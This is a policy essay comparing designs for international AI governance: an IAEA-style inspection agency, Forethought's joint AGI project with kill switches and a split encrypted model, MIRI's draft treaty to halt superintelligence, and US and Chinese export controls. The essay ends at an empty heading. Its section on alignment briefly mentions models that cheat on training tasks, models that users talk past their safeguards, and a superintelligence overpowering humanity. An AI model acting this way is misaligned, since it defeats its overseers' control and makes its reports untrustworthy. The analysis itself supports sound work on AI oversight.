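Donald Trump, however, rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN in September 2026, one day after 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). A week later, the White House accord committed American companies to outside auditors. The administration evidently accepts some checking as long as no foreign body does it.

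### One training run under an agency

Suppose an agreement requires approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, and a company plans one of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. On 500,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak, training would take about 116 days.

The company would first send a declaration to its national regulator, which would pass it to the agency. The declaration would give the location of the chips, the amount of compute, the planned safety tests and the protection for the finished model. Inspectors would then visit the data centre and compare what they found with the declaration.

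Inspectors could not test a model before it was trained, so a licence to train must rest on forecasts from earlier models, which can be wrong. The agency would therefore do better to decide in stages: before training, at agreed points during it, before the company used the model internally, and before release. The stage before internal use is easy to overlook, but it matters because harm can happen during testing, as it did in July's attack on Hugging Face.

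Somebody then has to approve or refuse each run. If a board of governments votes, rivals of the company's home country will have a reason to vote no. The agency could avoid this by letting its technical staff decide on published criteria, with the board able to overrule them only by a large majority. In a milder arrangement, closer to what Ho and colleagues describe, the national regulator would issue the licence and the agency would check that the regulator was doing its job. Governments would accept that more readily, but a regulator may be lenient with a company that its government regards as a national asset.

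Suppose the agency approves the run, and on day 60 inspectors discover that the company has connected a second, undeclared cluster. The agency can demand an explanation and report the breach to its members, but it cannot switch off the machines. The company's own government can, but if it refuses, other members could block its AI exports or stop selling it chips. Anything harsher would probably go to the UN Security Council. These measures might come too late. The IAEA's board normally meets five times a year, and if the agency's board met as often, the company could finish the remaining 56 days of training between two meetings unless somebody called a special session.

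### What the IAEA can do, and where AI differs

The IAEA does less than many proposals for an "IAEA for AI" assume. States that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, adds that the agency sets safety standards and runs an emergency centre through which countries can share information and ask for help. But national regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors, so the agency's work offers no precedent for approving or refusing training runs.

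The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. Around the turn of the century Iran secretly began a nuclear programme, and whistleblowers exposed it, not the agency's inspectors. The inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and Iran later accepted limits on the programme and extensive inspections as part of a deal. The inspectors gave the negotiators valuable facts that both sides had to deal with, but they could not stop the United States from withdrawing from the deal in 2018.

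A right to inspect can also go unused. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons can carry out a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site at 12 hours' notice. No state asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because requesting one amounts to a public accusation.

The analogy between the IAEA and an AI agency is weakest for the United States and China, where inspection would matter most because they have the most capable AI systems. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not oblige those five to accept inspections, and they have opened only the sites they chose to open. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, so it would be asking the strongest states to accept what the IAEA has mostly asked of weaker ones.

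AI compute also differs from plutonium in that the amount needed to reach a dangerous capability keeps falling. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that figure does not shrink every year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 10^26 after two years to catch the same capability. Christoph's plan includes a fixed threshold that is now far too low. It treats a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, as one marker of AGI development. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish that run in two and a half days, and GPT-3, a 2020 model that nobody considers AGI, took more than three times as much compute.

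Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reported that Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. He is right about models, but the most advanced chips are easier to control, as uranium is, because only a few countries can make them. An agency would have its best chance while dangerous AI still requires hundreds of thousands of chips.

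Wasil notes that governments created the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon does, whereas experts still disagree about when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what it would look like. Even with that shared understanding, governments took 12 years after the bombings to set up the agency.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, governments considered something much stronger than inspection. A group of advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would fail to enforce a ban on national weapons programmes. If countries could lawfully run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product. The group proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry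 out all dangerous activities itself. Any enrichment plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's choice as American delegate, presented a plan along these lines to the UN's new atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, own or manage every plant that could make material for bombs, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries could still use atomic energy for harmless purposes, such as medicine, under licence from the authority. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

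Baruch added a demand that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Without this rule, the Soviet Union or the United States could have broken the agreement and then used its veto as a permanent member of the Security Council to block any punishment. Dean Acheson, the senior official who had overseen the earlier report, thought the demand was a mistake. He expected it to make Soviet agreement even less likely, and he believed the real protection was early warning of a violation, which would give other countries time to respond.

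Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

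Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and might have rejected any plan. The American terms also made it easy for him to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Even after that, American scientists would have known how to make them. Soviet leaders could also expect a body staffed and run by a UN majority to side with Washington. Any state that leads in AI and offers to share control once the system works will face the same suspicion.

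### Forethought's joint project

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, published the most detailed recent design for a joint project, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The note is tentative, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, a higher bar than most definitions set. The project would build AGI first and eventually superintelligence.

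Forethought's proposed AGI project is modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Under Intelsat's interim rules, the American partner at first held about 61% of the votes. A later treaty capped any single member at 40%. Forethought's project would also start under interim rules, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

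Nine countries would found it. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips. Taiwan is also essential, but Forethought leaves it out as a founder to make it easier for China to join later. Any other government could become a member by buying equity and accepting the rules, as could large companies.

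| Holder | Share of equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally between countries, half by population |
| Other members, including companies | 23% | Sold in stages; companies get profits but no votes |

Voting power is proportional to equity. Most questions need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company gets the development contract, what values and limits the AI must have, when to deploy a model, and how to enforce the rules.

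If the two-thirds threshold applies to all equity, the nine founders together hold 67%, just enough to meet it. But if only voting shares count, and companies, whose shares carry no votes, have bought the whole 23%, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then reach two-thirds alone, and only the requirement for the founders' agreement would constrain it. The main proposal includes that requirement, but Forethought's draft treaty omits it, so anyone adopting the draft would need to restore it.

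The United States could also block any major decision, since no two-thirds majority is possible without it. That includes decisions on enforcement, so it could veto its own punishment, which Baruch wanted to prevent any power from doing. Forethought relies on physical checks instead. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

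The project would have a monopoly on the most advanced training. Under the draft treaty, members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's permission and under oversight to verify that they were not giving it the ability to automate much of AI research. Reaching that limit would take about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their peak. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved. Private firms could train models freely below the limit and apply for permission to exceed it. They could also invest in the project and compete for the contract to do its development.

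Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably stayed below the limit and did not attack members. They would get access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut countries not in good standing out of AI-related trade.

Forethought tentatively prefers a joint project to the alternatives. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race or a conflict. But it would be harder to set up, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could get stuck in the Security Council. Regulated private firms would innovate more and leave power less concentrated. But they would keep racing each other, leaving less time to deal with systems that do not do what people want, and they would probably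 protect the models less well than governments could. A project run by the United States alone would be faster and easier to keep secret, but one government could more easily use AGI to dominate everyone else.

The comparison is weakest on China, because a ban on rival training binds only the countries that accept it. China could buy a minority stake, but it would have to stop its own most advanced training and trust a body in which the United States has the majority. The Soviet Union refused a similar bargain when it was much further behind the United States than China is now. If China also refuses, the project will have a monopoly only among its members, who will still be racing China and may have given it a new reason to hurry.

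### Pooling compute under many governments

A multi-sovereign design tries to solve this by giving no country a majority and letting every member stop the project. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few secure sites, starting with the largest existing data centres. All AI research above a threshold would happen there. Governments would use the resulting models on monitored machines for approved purposes. Quotas would gradually shift computing power towards countries according to their population and needs.

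The organisation would begin with a strong executive, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority after the Second World War. The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing power.

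Governments would also hold powers that did not depend on the organisation, meant to protect them even if somebody took control of it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could together switch off a dangerous cluster. The clusters would stand far from cities so that, as a last resort, a country could attack them without killing many people.

A low threshold for switching off makes it hard to shield a cheat but makes blackmail easier. Three in ten members could threaten to halt everyone's research unless they got a larger quota, and countries that had come to depend on the models would find that threat hard to resist. The option of attacking a data centre works only while leaders believe that a strike would not start a wider war. The United States would also have to hand over far more computing power than anyone else, in return for protection against a danger its government may not believe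 is real.

### Slow decisions, stolen models and decisive power

Critics of all these designs say that international bodies are too slow for AI. Ho and colleagues concede that standard-setting is usually slow, and suggest that an agency work with faster expert groups. Governments can move quickly when they want to. The coal and steel plan went from a speech in May 1950 to a working authority in August 1952. But those six countries were not competing to build a decisive weapon, and even two years is a long time at the present pace of AI. Forethought's proposal would gain speed by letting the United States settle most questions alone, which helps only if the other members accept that.

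A joint project can also move too fast. Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. In return, the project would have a large enough lead to pause for a few months at the most dangerous points. That trade-off is reasonable only if the members then agree to pause, which may be difficult after they have invested enormous sums in going ahead. The lead would also be worth much less if somebody stole the model.

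Theft is a serious problem for a joint project, which would own the models most worth stealing and have staff from many countries working on them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which examines a project under a single government's control, warns that a careless or insecure one could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Supporters reply that a few well-guarded sites are easier to protect than many competing companies. They are probably right about outside thieves, but the argument is less convincing when the thief is the host government. Splitting an encrypted model between countries protects it in storage, but somebody has to decrypt it to run it, and a government that seizes the building may be able to copy it or disconnect the kill switch.

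The most serious objection to a joint project is that one body would control the most powerful technology in the world. Forethought itself lists concentration of power among its main hesitations. It answers that several democracies will watch one another more closely than one government watches itself, and that the project could forbid any AI from being loyal to a single country or person. Both safeguards would have to still work after the majority owner no longer needed its partners' money, chips or consent. An inspection agency is less dangerous in this respect because it owns no advanced AI, but it would not stop the race between companies.

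A joint project also needs inspectors. As Wasil explains, it reduces the danger of a race only if nobody does the same research elsewhere, and somebody has to check that. The advisers of 1946 had a useful answer to part of this problem. Under a general ban on outside projects, inspectors can treat any such project as a breach without having to judge its purpose, though they would still have to find it.

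Forethought argues that the United States might agree to a joint project to share costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips, and that its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if it refused. The strength of these reasons depends on what American leaders expect. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity did, they have little reason to give up control, and sharing costs is the main attraction. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they might accept far more, and allies' threats would become more believable. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that a joint project is more likely if they hold the second. They may come to expect an explosion only when it is close, so Forethought wants a detailed plan ready beforehand.

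## The case for a treaty that halts development

Supporters of a halt agreement think that an inspection agency would fail to stop dangerous superintelligence projects because nobody can yet tell which ones to refuse. They think a joint project would fail too, since its engineers could not yet control what they built. They therefore want states to forbid development beyond a set level, everywhere, until somebody can solve both problems.

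The most detailed draft of such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The draft came out in November 2025 and appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

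### Why supporters think nobody should build it yet

An automated training process sets the billions of numerical parameters that determine an AI model's behaviour. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal, so developers can only train, test and train again. Making AI systems pursue the goals people intend is called alignment, and Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to solve this problem in time. Users can still talk models into giving answers that developers have tried to block, and models still cheat on the tasks they are trained on. These problems should be far easier to solve than controlling a superintelligence. Developers can also try again when a fix fails, but they might not get a second attempt with a system able to overpower humanity.

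The draft says that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. That figure is a summary of widely varying opinions. In a 2023 survey the draft cites, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so most gave less. But the argument would still be strong at 1%. It depends more on whether a halt would lower the risk, and not just move the work to people who ignore the ban.

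The authors insist that a halt must reach every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else did. They also want the halt to come early, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train the next one.

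### The campaign for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. It does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met.

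Early signatories of the call to ban AI superintelligence included Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 names in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

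The campaign reached the US Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence anywhere, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the bill would ban AGI too.

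Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Associated Press, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Fortune, 2026). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

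Some heads of AI companies have accepted part of the argument. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. A treaty is meant to assure each party that the others are pausing too. However, a pause to catch up on safety work is a much smaller commitment than a ban that might last for decades.

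### The 2023 compute cap

Draft treaties predate the campaign. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a moratorium on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulation of those above 10^21. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the limits. States would report their own hardware and negotiate later over an agency to check the reports. Because the draft banned possessing and using systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as developing them, it would have outlawed GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

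MIRI's draft keeps the 10^24 figure but lets people keep using existing models. It spells out most of the enforcement that the earlier draft left for later. Miotti is still campaigning, and in September urged governments not to wait for another warning shot (Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

### Who would run MIRI's agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus, so either could block a proposal. Other states could join the agreement and might later join the Council, but until then they would have no vote.

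A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and defining forbidden research. If delay would be dangerous, its director-general could change the limits immediately, for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need the Council's approval.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft had a council of fifteen states that took most decisions by majority. A council of two is more acceptable to the United States and China, but it brings back the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946. Inspectors could not make a short-notice visit to a suspected site unless both members agreed, so either country could block a visit to its own sites.

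The draft partly makes up for this by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both powers, which would also use their own intelligence services. Any party could then act alone against a violator. Oddly, a state would need the Council's consent to inspect a suspicious data centre but could bomb it as a last resort without that consent.

### Limits on training, chips and research

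The agreement sorts training runs by size:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side may refuse.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden. Further training of a model that already exists is forbidden above 10^23 FLOP.

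The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless either power objected.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

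The second set of rules applies to chips because they are easier to count than training runs. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

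The draft gives states 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared facilities. That is probably too short, because the proposal's own timetable allows two years for finding the smallest ones.

The third set of rules restricts research. States would prohibit or closely supervise work to make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, to train it across scattered sites that inspectors cannot watch, to design better AI chips, or to improve how factories make them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each state would have an agency to punish violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

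### How long a forbidden training run would take

An example shows how the limits on training and chips work together. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10^17 a second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | About 5 years |
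| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume lower-precision arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast, and 50% chip utilization. By their estimates, 16 chips would take two years, 1,000 would take 12 days, and 10,000 would take just over one day.

Under either set of assumptions, the largest unmonitored cluster is too slow to be a practical way to break the ban. But it could pass 10^22 FLOP within weeks, so inspectors would probably miss some runs that developers should have reported.

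Larger hidden clusters are a much more serious problem. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. Somebody could spread them over 63 sites, each small enough to escape monitoring. The draft therefore forbids owners to link such sites and bans research that would make it easier to train a model across them.

A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips could finish a forbidden training run in three days. Under the draft agreement's dispute procedure, a state has five days to explain suspicious activity, so the run could be over before the explanation was due. Enforcement therefore depends on finding the chips before anyone starts training on them.

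But a run that passes 10^24 FLOP would not necessarily produce anything dangerous, since many models in ordinary use were trained with more. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Forethought's joint project would require permission, would take nearly eight years on the same 10,000 chips. How long that margin lasts depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

### From diplomacy to force

A state that suspected another of cheating would first notify that state and the Council. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council then found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Because the Council needs consensus, it seems unlikely to find against either of its own members.

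Protective Actions include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. A party could take them against members and non-members if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat was gone. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

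Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. As in the 1946 plan, inspectors would not have to judge intentions, but a state could attack a data centre over a forbidden but harmless training run. The Council would review each action afterwards, and again either member could block a finding against itself.

The text states these threats on the grounds that clear threats deter better and that written conditions may prevent abuse. The promise not to retaliate would be very hard to keep if one nuclear power bombed another's data centre.

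Leaving the agreement would not free a state from these threats. The state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government might well hesitate to join an agreement that was so hard to leave.

### A staged start

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign all this, and sketch six stages by which states might get there:

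1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips within their own borders.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
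4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. States apply the solutions and build superintelligence safely.

The alert channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. But many supporters of voluntary cooperation would stop there, and nothing in the plan ensures that governments would go on to the third stage. According to the notes to the earlier draft, the situation is already too out of hand to take smaller steps first.

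MIRI answers doubts about political will by saying that many policies look impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. That is true, but July's attack on Hugging Face was a serious warning, and the American and British governments still do not support a ban.

The agreement has no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to proceed. The halt would therefore postpone something like a joint project, possibly for decades.

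### What the authors concede, and how they answer objections

Scher and colleagues list substantial drawbacks to a halt. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. They think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, possibly fewer than ten people, might hold unrivalled power. This is a good argument against racing to build superintelligence, but a weaker one against an agency or a joint project, which would also limit a private company's control.

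A common technical objection is that better algorithms would make these thresholds obsolete, just as they would an agency's. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in an estimate cited in the proposal, training that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in just over six years. To keep pace, the technical body would have to cut its limit from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP within three years. By then the 16 chips that anyone may run unmonitored could do the forbidden training in about ten weeks, so the chip limit would have to fall too. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to do such training.

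The authors propose restricting the research itself. They say they dislike doing so, but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They compare it with American law on nuclear weapons, under which some information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. They also think the policing is manageable, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. However, nuclear secrets were mostly in government hands from the start, whereas much of the knowledge needed to train AI is already public. A small group could also test a new idea with little equipment.

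The restrictions are also based on the assumption that people do the research. The drafters judged that AI at the time did not seem capable enough to speed up AI development substantially. That assumption is no longer safe now that Anthropic's AI leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. Officials can interview a few thousand researchers, but a company can run 30,000 AI agents at once, and the draft would let people keep using the models that power them.

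The paper anticipated this, warning that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to monitor what people use existing models for, which is harder and more intrusive than monitoring training. An agreement signed today would probably need such controls from the start. This is a serious gap in the draft, but it also supports the paper's warning that waiting makes a halt harder.

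Another objection is that a short pause might be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. The proposal responds that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones may not be safe enough to trust with it. It accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but calls for an agreement that can last longer in case it does not.

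The most damaging objection is that a covert project could build superintelligence first while everyone else kept the rules. The proposed treaty would rely on inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum, to find such a project. A stricter treaty could require the destruction of existing chips and the factories that make them, so a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters rejected this because it would also end the safe use of current AI, and because they are optimistic about verification. Still, they admit that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

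One argument for a treaty halting development is that a government would gain nothing by cheating, since a superintelligence built in secret would be no easier to control than one built openly. But this would deter only governments that believe it, so the other parties would still need to be able to stop one that cheated.

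## The case for deterrence and national advantage instead of shared rules

Even the strictest draft treaty ultimately relies on individual states to detect violations and stop them, by force if necessary. People who distrust global authority therefore doubt that such a treaty adds much. Some want a responsible country to stay ahead of its rivals and deny them the means to catch up. Others expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening to disable any project that goes too far. Still others think a world body strong enough to enforce rules on AI would be more dangerous than AI itself.

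### Staying ahead

An agreement restrains only those who keep it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built up a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true size only when scientists defected. A hidden AI project might need fewer people and benefit the cheating country far more. A country that means to behave responsibly might therefore do more good by leading in AI than by relying on an agreement. The leader can build defences first and slow down before a dangerous step without losing its lead.

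The US administration has taken roughly this position since early 2025, when Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive had urged the industry to slow down, Donald Trump said in Ireland that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

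Trump has been less consistent about how large those risks are. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that within two days he had called them a hoax and himself a sufficient guardrail. On the day of his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By November he was telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he believed China had no such restrictions. But China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, though its rules mostly cover what a chatbot may say, and they do not limit how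 capable a model can be.

The argument for a lead is stronger if the risks are real. A lead helps safety by giving the leader time to be careful, but a government that sees no danger has no reason to use that time. The lead also has to be long enough for the safety work. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States. With that lead, American developers could stop for six months before China caught up, or for much less if China stole their best model, which Wildeford and Delaney thought it very likely could. Six months would not be enough if making advanced AI safe takes two years.

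### Export controls as strategy

The main American tool for lengthening the lead is control over who can buy advanced chips, but the policy has swung back and forth. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

The controls are now strictest for the newest chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply these chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is outside China. Chinese firms may have bought them without licences for the previous 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although some officials denied there had been a gap in the controls.

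Nvidia can sell China the older H200 with a licence. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory, so these sales add substantially to China's computing capacity. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Chinese companies have also been able to use data centres abroad to rent chips they could not buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*), and rented chips are as good as owned ones for training a model.

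On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the loophole that lets Chinese firms rent American AI chips overseas. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and adds licence requirements for five more countries. But the rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, so Chinese firms could still rent the chips in early December.

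China's government speaks more favourably of global rules, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But on 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

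| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls cover | Advanced chips, and soon chips for data centres that serve restricted firms | Technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters, including the deployment of restricted models abroad |
| What remains open | Licensed sales of older chips such as the H200 | Access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces; technology already public |
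| Status on 6 December 2026 | Licence rule for Chinese-owned buyers in force; rental rule due in February 2027 | Draft; exporters must register the listed technologies in advance |

Each government is protecting what it thinks the other lacks. China's draft would do little to stop people misusing open-weight models, because it exempts technology that is already public, but it would help keep the most valuable unpublished work in China.

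Chip controls slow a rival but do not stop it, and smuggling weakens them further. If China keeps building despite the pressure, the United States can only respond under this strategy by building faster. The strategy also requires cooperation from the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines, and from those that host the data centres Chinese firms rent. The United States can pressure these countries, but it cannot run the controls alone, so even a strategy of national advantage depends on some shared rules among suppliers.

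A more serious worry is that the strategy might succeed. A country so far ahead that no rival could resist it would have a "decisive strategic advantage", and a rival that saw this coming might go to war to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the leader reassure its rivals that it would not use such power against them, which might keep them from attacking. However, the rivals could not enforce that promise once the leader had such power.

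### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

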